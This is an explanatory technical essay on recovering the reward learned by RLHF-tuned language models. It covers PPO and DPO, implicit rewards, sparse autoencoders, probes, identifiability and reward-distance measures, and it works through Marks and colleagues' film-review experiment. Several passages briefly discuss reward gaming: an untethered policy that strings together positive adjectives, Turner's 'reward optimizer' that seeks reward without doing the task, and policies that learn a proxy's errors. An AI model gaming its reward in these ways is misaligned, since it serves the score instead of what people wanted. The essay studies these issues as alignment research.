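# Recovering the learned reward from the activations of RLHF-tuned language models

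## How RLHF changes a model, and how its activations are read

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from a system built from people's judgments of the model's responses. Recovering the learned reward means using the tuned model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to work out what the scores favoured.

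Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, studied nearly the simplest version of this problem. They tuned small language models to continue film reviews, using a reward that summed word scores from a published table. To test whether the table could be recovered from a tuned model, they trained a second, far smaller model to estimate a word's score from the first model's activations. In the tuned GPT-Neo-125m (125 million parameters), the estimate for "bad" was −2.29, close to the table's −2.5, but the estimate for "precious" was −0.81, whereas the table has 2.7. Tuning may have left no trace of the score for "precious", or it may have left one that the second model estimated badly. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what tuning does to a model and what the methods for reading its activations can detect.

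### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic pipeline, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. This is the base model, though the field also uses "base" for the rawer model before any instruction training. Developers then collect human comparisons between responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and tune the language model against the reward model's scores. The model being tuned is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are words.

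People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, so the raw data are comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model whose next-word prediction layer was replaced with an output that gives one number for a whole response.

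To get from pairs to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training makes the labelers' choices as probable as possible under the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the labeler preferred and y⁻ is the other one.

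This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that can differ from prompt to prompt (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The InstructGPT team chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' demonstration answers averaged 0. A word table is an easier target in this respect because its zero is meaningful.

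### Tuning the policy

With a reward in hand, developers look for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward when prompts x come from the training set and the policy writes the responses y. In the second, π₀ is the base model and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and base model assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. Without the penalty, the optimiser can settle on text that scores well but is otherwise useless. For example, if the reward is a table of word scores, the best-scoring review is a string of the most positive adjectives.

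The classic optimiser for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts a penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word) for departing from the base model. A value network predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to a better outcome than predicted, and less likely if they led to a worse one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by a large amount in one update. The value network is normally a separate copy of a language model, and in InstructGPT it began as a copy of the reward model. A newer method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no value network and instead compares each response with others written for the same prompt.

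How much of the reward model gets into the policy this way? Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the update that these methods build on. In its plainest form, leaving the penalty aside, it is

∇J = E[R · Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | text so far)].

R is the reward for the whole response, and it appears only as a multiplier. Whether the reward model is a large network, a table or a coin toss, it affects the policy's weights only through one number (after PPO's adjustments, one number per token), on which the size and sign of the update depend. The procedure doesn't transfer the reward model's workings to the policy. Two word tables that agree on every text the policy writes during tuning therefore produce exactly the same tuned policy, however much they disagree about everything else.

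When tuning ends, developers discard the reward model. The policy writes text without it and never had to contain a copy of it. The policy might learn to represent something much like the reward because computing it is useful while writing, or it might learn a few habits (praise the film, avoid "boring") that get most of the score. Training for reward could produce either result. Similarities between the two networks would be weak evidence that the policy had learned the reward. In InstructGPT, both the reward model and the policy started from GPT-3 models tuned on the same kind of demonstrations, so they had a lot in common before reward training began.

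Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, removes the reward model from the start. The objective J has an exact solution: multiply the base model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solve that formula for r, and the reward becomes β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. (This is the implicit reward.) Put it into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

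−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the base model. Training requires no separate scoring stage and no sampling of responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still pulls the policy towards the base model through π₀. This changes the target for anyone trying to recover a reward, because a DPO-tuned policy is trained on which of two responses was better, not on scores for individual responses.

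Developers of current models do much more than this. Lambert describes preference tuning as one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In some recent recipes, developers train several specialist models and then distil them into one. Many rewards have probably shaped a released model. Recovering the reward is easier with a small model tuned once, on a reward that the experimenter wrote down.

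### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network applied to each token separately, transforms the result. The model adds the output of each step to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. "Activations" refers to all of these intermediate vectors. RLHF changes the model's weights, so the same sentence produces different activations before and after tuning. Marks and colleagues, who read activations from the MLPs, define a model's "learned feedback patterns" as the differences that make its outputs score better in tuning.

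A model can represent more properties of text than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. This is called superposition. It works when most properties are absent from most text, because then few of the overlapping directions are in use at once. It also means that a single neuron, which is one number in the activation vector, responds to a mix of properties and often doesn't stand for anything with a name.

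A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the jumble. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations they have collected from the model. Given an activation vector a, it computes a list of strengths s, one per dictionary entry, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

s = ReLU(W_E·a + b), â = W_D·s.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of the matrix W_D are the dictionary, and each column is one feature. Training minimises

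‖a − â‖² + α · (sum of the strengths).

The first part, the reconstruction loss, increases as the reconstruction becomes less accurate. The second, the sparsity loss, increases with the total strength of the features, so minimizing it drives most strengths to zero. If α is too large, the reconstruction becomes less accurate. If α is too small, the number of active features rises sharply and they stop being interpretable, as Marks and colleagues saw in their runs.

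Take a toy model with two neurons and the activation (1, 2). Suppose the dictionary has a "praise" feature along (0.8, 0.6) and a "film title" feature along (−0.6, 0.8). Then

(1, 2) = 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8).

The token has the praise feature at strength 2 and the film title feature at strength 1. Neither neuron alone shows these strengths, because each mixes the two features. The reconstruction is perfect, and the sparsity loss is 3α.

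Suppose the dictionary has one more entry, pointing along (0.45, 0.89), which is almost exactly the direction of (1, 2). That entry alone reconstructs the vector at strength 2.24, for a sparsity loss of 2.24α, which is lower than the loss from using the two separate entries. If praise and film titles mostly appear together in the sample, training will tend to favour the blended entry, although the toy model has two separate properties and no blend. Marks and colleagues list among their method's limitations that SAEs can learn compositions of features, or features that are not in the activations at all.

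### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some quantity from activations. If it predicts well on examples it has not seen, the quantity is decodable, meaning that the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for the probe to extract. The language model may not use that information. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

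Ablation tests whether a model uses a feature. Researchers set the feature to zero while the model runs and observe how its output changes. Marks and colleagues did this with features that looked relevant to the tuning task, and compared the average reward of the model's completions before and after. A drop in reward suggests that the model's performance depended on those features. The result can mislead in two ways. Another part of the network may carry the same information, so removing a feature that matters changes nothing. Zeroing a feature may also push the activations into a state that no ordinary text produces, making the output worse for reasons unrelated to what the feature represents.

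Steering instead adds a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. If the reviews become more positive and their scores rise, adding the direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour, at least at that strength. The model may still not rely on that direction without steering.

A feature can pass all of these tests without representing reward. In the film-review case, a "positive sentiment" feature would very likely be decodable, would be needed for cheerful completions, and would produce more of them when amplified. Sentiment is useful for a model to compute even if it was never rewarded. A feature is more likely to represent the reward itself if it also matches the reward's peculiarities, such as this table's values of 3.1 for "masterpiece" and 1.9 for "funny".

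### Three gaps

A mismatch between the recovered reward and what people wanted can arise at several stages, and readers cannot tell which from the reported numbers.

A reward model captures people's preferences imperfectly. In the InstructGPT work, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, so no single score per response can suit them all. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective". The word table, for example, gives a review that says "hardly a masterpiece" full credit for "masterpiece". A policy that had learned the table perfectly would have learned this error too, and a perfect recovery of the reward would reproduce it.

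The policy does not learn the training reward exactly, because the penalty restrains it, tuning stops at some point, and it gets no feedback on text it never writes. In a side experiment, Marks and colleagues used a trained sentiment classifier as the reward and found many features in the tuned model about opinions of films. They still concluded from those feature descriptions that "it cannot be shown that the model has properly internalized the reward model".

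The reward recovered from the activations also differs from what the policy learned. The SAE may produce features that each mix several concepts, the probe may be too simple, and researchers may be studying the wrong layers.

The −0.81 for "precious" could come from either of the last two. Marks and colleagues offer both explanations for the weaker results on the word table. A linear probe on five MLP layers may be unable to recover scores for single words even from a model that learned them closely. Or the models may not have learned the scores of words that rarely came up in tuning, which would fit Marks and colleagues' finding that the probe did worse on such words. The good estimates are ambiguous too. A reading of −2.29 for "bad" is to be expected if tuning taught the model the table, but also if the model already grouped "bad" with the negative words long before tuning and the probe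 converted that grouping into a score.

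## Deciding what is to be recovered and how to measure a match

Whether a policy learned the table's score for "precious" depends on what counts as learning it. People use "learned reward" to mean at least three things, and a policy can have one without the others.

Researchers sometimes use "learned reward" to mean a quantity inside the model that rises and falls with the training reward as the text changes. The model may represent this quantity as a direction in its activations or as some other pattern that a simple probe can read. We can call it the "encoded reward."

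Researchers sometimes use "learned reward" to mean whatever tuning changed in the model. Marks and colleagues' learned feedback patterns are an example. Searching for these changes produces a list of features that grew stronger, grew weaker or took on new effects. The list doesn't assign a number to any text, so comparing it with the word table requires a rule for turning features into scores.

The "learned reward" sometimes means the implicit reward, the reward for which the policy would be optimal given its base model and the penalty for moving away from it. Computing it requires only the output probabilities of the policy and the base model, not their activations.

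Suppose tuning taught a film-review policy to praise the film and to avoid the word "boring". Its implicit reward would be high for gushing reviews, because tuning made them more probable. A comparison with the base model would probably find a stronger praise feature. A search for an encoded reward might find only a sentiment direction that the base model already had. All three findings could be correct, but if a paper reported only one of them as "the learned reward", readers would not know what the other two methods would find.

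### Whether a policy has to represent reward at all

Training a model for reward doesn't guarantee that the model encodes that reward, as AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. On his account, reward in methods such as PPO strengthens whichever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, the robot's network is processing trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the recognition of trash and the movements towards it. Nothing in the network has to refer to the button. Similarly, when a review earns 3.1 points for "masterpiece", the update strengthens whatever made the policy write that word. Training would strengthen a running tally of points only if the policy already kept something like one and used it to choose words.

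Turner adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects gets as much reward as an agent that seeks the goal.

The policy-gradient formula, which uses reward only as a multiplier, is compatible with Turner's account but doesn't prove it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, reports the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this happens. Turner softened his position in a note added in 2025, conceding that language models already learn about reward in pretraining, so RLHF may well reinforce thoughts about it.

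Most of that dispute concerns motives. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, and allows that such an agent may contain no explicit representation of reward. A policy could also contain an accurate estimate of its score and do nothing to pursue it. So neither finding an encoded reward nor failing to find one would show whether a policy pursues reward.

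For anyone recovering a reward, Turner's argument is mainly a warning about what to expect by default. It applies most strongly to the encoded reward. A good probe result could show that a particular model does track its reward, but only on texts where the reward diverges from the features that usually accompany it, such as a review containing "hardly a masterpiece". Turner's account predicts the changes made by tuning, so the objection doesn't apply to a search for them, though that search may find habits that don't amount to a reward function. The objection doesn't apply to the implicit reward either, because an implicit reward exists for every policy, even one fine-tuned with no reward at all. For the same reason, its existence is no evidence about what the network represents.

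### Deriving the implicit reward

The exact solution that DPO relies on, written out for one prompt x, is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β).

The sum runs over all possible responses, and Z(x) does the rescaling. Taking logarithms turns this into β times the log ratio of tuned to base probability, plus a prompt term:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

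To see why no other policy does better, put this expression for r into the tuning objective J for that prompt. The base-model terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. The formula for r therefore gives the training reward whenever tuning has reached this optimum.

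Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1. Multiplying each base probability by e^r gives 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074, which sum to Z = 1.733. Dividing by Z gives the tuned probabilities in the table. The last two columns are for a policy whose training stopped partway.

| Response | Base probability | Training reward | Tuned probability | Log ratio | Half-trained probability | Log ratio |
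|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.784 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.173 | −0.55 | 0.24 | −0.22 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.042 | −1.55 | 0.11 | −0.60 |

For the fully tuned policy, the log ratios are one point apart, exactly as the rewards are, but each is 0.55 lower than the corresponding reward. The difference is log Z, which can't be computed without the rewards one is trying to recover. Response B had a reward of zero, but it lost nearly half its probability and has a negative log ratio because A scored higher on the same prompt. A negative implicit reward therefore means that a response scored worse than the alternatives, even if the reward model never gave it a negative reward.

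*Direct Preference Optimization* groups rewards into equivalence classes. Two rewards are in the same class if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and all rewards in a class lead to the same optimal policy. The log ratio gives the member of each class for which Σ π₀(y|x) e^(r/β) equals 1. This normalization is a convention and doesn't reveal the reward model's zero point.

The half-trained policy still has the responses in the right order, but its gaps are 0.49 and 0.37, while the true gaps are equal. Changing β can't fix this because it rescales both gaps by the same factor. The error can't be detected from the calculation either, because the half-trained policy is optimal for a reward with gaps of 0.49 and 0.37. A policy fully tuned with β = 2 would have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, which differ from the half-trained ones by about 0.01, so it would be hard to tell early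 stopping from a heavier penalty when estimating probabilities from samples.

The formula also depends on which objective the developers used. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the formula for a policy trained with a bonus for entropy (varied outputs) instead of a penalty for diverging from the base model. The reward is then α log π(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where α sets the size of the bonus, and the base model no longer appears. The paper shows that this corresponds to SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, except for SimPO's length adjustment and fixed margin between responses. Applying the entropy formula to the fully tuned policy above would give incorrect reward gaps of 1.51 and 1.41. The formula can also get the order wrong. With base probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and the same rewards, tuning under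 the KL penalty gives 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03, so the entropy formula would rank B above A although A has the higher reward.

The base model in the formula should be the checkpoint from just before RLHF, which outsiders often don't have. Developers often tune a model in several stages, and the log ratio between the final model and the pretrained model is the sum of the log ratios for each stage. Using the pretrained model as the base would therefore include all the effects of instruction training in a chat model's "reward".

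### What perfect data leave open

Inverse reinforcement learning is the long-standing problem of working out a reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found too many to identify a single one. The usual example is a constant reward, which is consistent with any agent's behaviour because it makes all behaviour optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, stress that this ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

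The reward is easier to identify in RLHF. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward no longer explains every policy once the agent also gets a bonus for entropy. Under a constant reward, that agent would spread its choices evenly, so any unevenness must come from the reward. With a KL penalty in place of the bonus, a constant reward would leave the policy identical to the base model, so any difference from the base model is informative about the reward, at least if the policy is at its optimum.

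In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what remains undetermined about the reward given infinite data of various kinds. For an entropy-regularised agent with a known temperature (β here), complete knowledge of the policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change. This result applies to RLHF because a KL penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a known reward of β log π₀(y|x).

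One of the two changes is potential shaping. Treat the text so far as a state s, the next token as an action a, and the lengthened text as the next state s′. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for finished texts, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on future reward, which for a short text can simply be 1. Say that "A true masterpiece" earns 0, 0 and 3.1 points for its three words. Set Φ to 2 for the unfinished text "A true" and to 0 elsewhere. The rewards become 0, 2 and 1.1, which still total 3.1. Shaping moves credit between tokens without changing what any whole response earns, except that a nonzero Φ for the bare prompt shifts every response to that prompt equally. So the prompt-only shift in the implicit reward is a special case of shaping, and behaviour alone cannot reveal which token a reward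 was for.

Knowing the form of the reward can undo this. If the training reward is a sum of fixed word scores, two reviews that differ in one word differ in reward by the difference between those two words' scores. An experimenter who knows this could rebuild the table of scores from such pairs, given β and a fully tuned policy. This method doesn't work with an ordinary reward model.

The other change, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. It has no effect in plain text generation, where adding a token has only one outcome, but it can have one in a conversation, where the next state includes the user's reply.

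All of this assumes that β is known. The policy depends on r/β, so doubling both the reward and β leaves it unchanged, and if β is unknown, the reward can be recovered only up to a positive multiple. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) fit a separate reward network to contrasts between tuned and base outputs. They leave β out of their reward formula and acknowledge that several rewards could induce the same policy. They want a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact one used in training.

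The spacing between rewards can be recovered only because policies are imperfect maximisers. If an agent always gave the best response, we could tell which response was best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove something similar about the human comparisons at the start of the pipeline. If labelers choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, their rate of disagreement shows how far apart two responses are, whereas perfectly consistent labelers would show only the order. Relying on this is fragile because the noise must have exactly the right form, and the proof also needs infinitely many repeated comparisons.

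Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use. The order of answers within a prompt survives every change discussed so far, and it is enough to tell whether the reward favoured flattery over accuracy in answers to a given question. The implicit reward can't show which prompts the reward model gave low scores to whatever the answer. Using the spacing between rewards requires assuming that tuning reached its optimum. Skalse and colleagues list this kind of assumption among the limits of their own results, since the data must come from the assumed process and in practice seldom quite does, as with the half-trained policy above.

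### Correlations, pairs and the top tenth

Researchers check a recovery by comparing the recovered rewards with the known training rewards on a set of texts. Pearson correlation is the usual first choice. It is 1 when a plot of one reward against the other is a rising straight line, and it doesn't change if one adds a constant to all the recovered rewards or multiplies them by a positive number. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on order. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs that have the same order under both rewards minus the share that have opposite orders. Pairwise accuracy is the share that have the same order.

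Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy can disagree badly. Suppose that five reviews have training rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and recovered rewards of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 10. The recovered rewards rank the top review correctly but reverse the order of the other four. Pearson is still 0.84, because the one outlying review dominates it, so reporting Pearson alone would make the recovery look successful. Spearman is 0, tau is −0.2 and pairwise accuracy is 40%.

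Tau and pairwise accuracy contain the same information when no two texts tie. Let C be the number of pairs ordered alike and D the number ordered oppositely. Then tau = (C − D)/(C + D), accuracy = C/(C + D), and so

accuracy = (1 + tau)/2.

An accuracy of 75% is equivalent to a tau of 0.5, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and a tau of 0. Converting results to the same measure before comparing papers helps, because 75% sounds much better than 0.5. Word tables produce many ties because most words aren't in them and score zero. The conversion still holds if one counts each tied pair as half right and keeps it in tau's denominator. It fails under other conventions, and papers don't always state which one they used.

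Overlap in the top tenth is the share of texts in the top 10% by recovered reward that are also in the top 10% by training reward. The overlap expected by chance is 10%. The top is measured separately because tuning pushes a policy towards high-reward texts, so mistakes there affect what the policy writes, while mistakes among mediocre texts may hardly matter. In the example of the five reviews, the overlap in the top fifth is 100%. With a few dozen texts, the top tenth contains only a handful, so a single text can change the overlap a lot.

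None of these measures detects a constant shift. If a recovery put every word three points too low, "masterpiece" would drop from 3.1 to 0.1 and "funny" from 1.9 to −1.1. Every correlation would still be 1, even though the score for "funny" had changed from a reward to a penalty. This doesn't matter for an implicit reward, whose absolute level can't be recovered anyway, but in a word table with a meaningful zero the shift is a real error, so the average absolute difference is worth reporting too.

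Most published figures pool texts from many prompts, which can make a recovery look much better or much worse than it is. For example, suppose a second prompt has the same base probabilities as the earlier three-response prompt, but all its rewards are ten points higher.

| | Training reward | Log-ratio recovery | Reversed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.45, −0.55, −1.55 | −1, 0, 1 |
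| Prompt 2 | 11, 10, 9 | 0.45, −0.55, −1.55 | 9, 10, 11 |
| Pearson within each prompt | | 1 | −1 |
| Pearson over all six | | 0.16 | 0.95 |

Pooling responses across prompts gives the log-ratio recovery a correlation of only 0.16, although it is as good as an implicit reward can be. The reversed recovery gets 0.95 because it separates easy prompts from hard ones, even though it gets every comparison between responses to the same prompt wrong. Subtracting each prompt's average before correlating, or computing tau within prompts and averaging, avoids both errors. The same problem affects probes on activations. A probe may predict a prompt's average reward very well, but that average has no effect on the optimal policy, so predicting it is weak evidence that the policy learned anything from tuning.

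### Distances built for reward functions

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to build these precautions into a single measure of the distance between rewards. This measure should be a pseudometric, which means the distance can be zero between rewards that aren't identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that rewards that differ numerically can lead to the same optimal policies, so the distance between such rewards should be zero.

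The first of these distances was EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are states and A an action, all drawn at random from chosen distributions. Any Φ added to R cancels out of this expression. The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

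If we treat a whole response as a single action that ends the episode, EPIC's first step subtracts the prompt's average reward and adds a constant that does not affect the Pearson correlation. EPIC then amounts to the within-prompt correction described above. It gives the log-ratio recovery a distance of 0 from the training reward and the reversed recovery a distance of 1.

EPIC is harder to apply at the level of tokens because it draws S and S′ independently. It therefore needs rewards for steps that can't happen, such as a review of one film becoming a review of another after a single token. Wulfe and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), object that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they are inaccurate. Their alternative, DARD, draws the next states from the environment's real transitions.

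Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the training reward lost by optimising the recovered reward instead. The bound includes a factor K, which grows when the texts used for the comparison cover the optimised policy's outputs poorly. If transitions are chosen uniformly, the best general guarantee is that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For language, the states are all possible texts, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice unless the comparison texts closely resemble what the optimised policies would write.

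Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise EPIC on other grounds: it no longer bounds regret when regret is measured relative to the range of reward that policies could get. Their own family of distances removes shaping and S′-redistribution from each reward, divides the result by its size, and measures the difference between the two rewards. A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

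That is a modest gain, in environments very unlike a language model. The choice of norm sometimes mattered more. Keeping EPIC's first step but changing how it measures size and difference reduced 0.778 to 0.052. Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances from samples in a simulated robot arm, and got about 0.9 for two rewards whose true distance is 0. They got 1.7 for a reward with the opposite sign, so the ranking was right, but a reader could have learned very little from the 0.9 alone. For rewards on whole responses, within-prompt correlations give most of the benefit and are much easier to interpret.

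### Retraining on the recovered reward

The remaining approach is to tune a fresh copy of the base model on the recovered reward and check whether the result behaves like the original policy or earns as much training reward. Beigi and colleagues report this test alongside a correlation. The approach is appealing because it uses the reward in its intended role and covers text that the optimiser finds during tuning, which a fixed test set cannot do.

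Gleave and colleagues explain why retraining a policy on the recovered reward can still be a misleading test. Retraining takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may be due to the optimiser rather than the reward. Retraining can also succeed with a wrong reward. Suppose people prefer A to B to C, but the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach A chooses it under either ranking, so the mistake shows only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C. A policy tuned with a KL penalty keeps some probability on B and C, so a careful comparison of probabilities could catch the error, though a comparison of typical outputs would probably miss it.

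Retraining is even less informative for the implicit reward. The original policy is by definition optimal for its own log ratio, so a new policy tuned on that log ratio with the same β and base model should match the original, whether or not the log ratio resembles the training reward. The half-trained policy in the table would pass this test, so passing shows only that the optimiser works. Retraining is a more informative test of a reward that researchers read from activations, because nothing guarantees in advance that such a reward will reproduce the policy.

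## Training a probe on the policy's sparse features

The estimates of −2.29 for "bad" and −0.81 for "precious" came from a six-step procedure that Marks and colleagues posted in 2023 and published at NeurIPS in 2024. They knew of no earlier general method for showing what RLHF had taught a language model in a form people could read. They wanted an encoded reward that they could compare with the score used in tuning. Their models are very small, and most of their choices have alternatives that could change the results.

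### A reward with known scores

The word table for the film reviews is VADER, in which people rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A word's score V is the average of ten ratings. The reward for a text s is

Reward(s) = clip( (1/5) · Σ V(word), −10, +10 ),

where the sum runs over the words in s, and clip replaces anything outside the range with the nearer limit. A review whose only listed words are "masterpiece" (3.1), "funny" (1.9) and "boring" (−1.3) gets 3.7/5 = 0.74. Marks and colleagues added the limits because PPO training collapsed without them. Ordinary text rarely comes near them, since a review would need 17 uses of "masterpiece" to reach the upper one.

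Marks and colleagues tuned Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m using the openings of IMDb film reviews as prompts. The reward counted the words in both the opening and the continuation. An opening's words shift the scores of all its continuations equally, so they matter only if the total reaches a limit.

They also tuned these models with DPO on two sets of paired responses, and added Gemma-2b-it, a two-billion-parameter model from Google that already follows instructions. The preferred response in each pair is the more helpful and harmless one in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, and the more toxic one in the toxic-dpo data.

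A word table has a true value for every word, so the experimenter can trace an error to a specific word, such as "precious", but nobody would tune a real assistant on one. Preference pairs are much closer to practice, but they have no scores, so we can check a probe only on whether it predicts the direction of the feedback. The sentiment classifier from the side experiment falls in between because it scores each text but not each word.

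### Picking five layers

The next step is to find where tuning changed the model most. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Reward Models in RLHF-Tuned Language Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the study, calculate each layer's change by taking the Euclidean distance between each array of weights or biases before and after tuning, then adding up the distances. They kept the MLPs of the five layers with the highest totals because they expected those layers to hold most of what the model had learned in tuning. This also avoided training SAEs on layers that had changed little.

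The rule leaves out only one of Pythia-70m's six layers. It is more selective for Pythia-160m, which has twelve layers, and mostly picked late ones.

How much a layer's weights changed is only an indirect guide to where the model represents reward. A late layer might change a lot because it now makes "boring" a less likely next word, which doesn't require estimating how well the review is scoring. And a layer whose own weights didn't change can still carry new information if earlier layers changed.

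Towards the end of the project, Marks and colleagues tried the lowest layers instead, and the SAEs did better on their training measures. On Pythia-160m, the reconstruction loss fell from 0.053 to 0.023, and the average number of active features fell from about 29 to 17. This shows that early activations are easier to compress, but not that they contain the reward. Early layers are closer to the identity of the word than to any judgment of the text.

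Other evidence points to the middle of the network. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for over a hundred properties on Gemma-2-9B and found that ordinary probes worked best at layer 20, roughly halfway up. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, chose the same layer of the chat version when probing for harmful requests. Neither team was looking for reward, so these results don't settle where reward would be, but they suggest a simpler way to choose a layer than weight movement. One could fit a probe at every layer and choose the layer whose probe does best on held-out texts.

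Both of those teams read the residual stream, whereas Marks and colleagues read the MLPs. The residual stream accumulates the output of every step, while an MLP's activations show only that MLP's own contribution. Reading MLPs therefore helps show which part of the model tuning altered, but it can miss information needed to recover the reward, such as a running total that attention steps maintain. Joining the activations of five MLPs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

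### Two dictionaries for each layer

For each chosen layer, Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs on the tuned policy's activations, one with as many features as the activation vector has dimensions and one with twice as many. The feature indices they list for Pythia-70m range from 6 to 506, which is consistent with a dictionary size of 512, the width of that model's residual stream.

Training two sizes is a way of checking which features are real. An SAE's dictionary varies with its size and from one training run to the next, so a feature that turns up in both dictionaries is less likely to be an accident. Marks and colleagues measure the overlap with mean max cosine similarity:

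MMCS(D, D′) = average over d in D of [ max over d′ in D′ of cos(d, d′) ].

The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over the features in one dictionary, of each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other. Suppose one dictionary has the praise feature (0.8, 0.6) and the film title feature (−0.6, 0.8), and the other has (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The highest similarity is 0.96 for praise and 0.8 for film title, so the MMCS is 0.88. Marks and colleagues rank the features by their highest similarity and keep the top ones, so praise would come first here.

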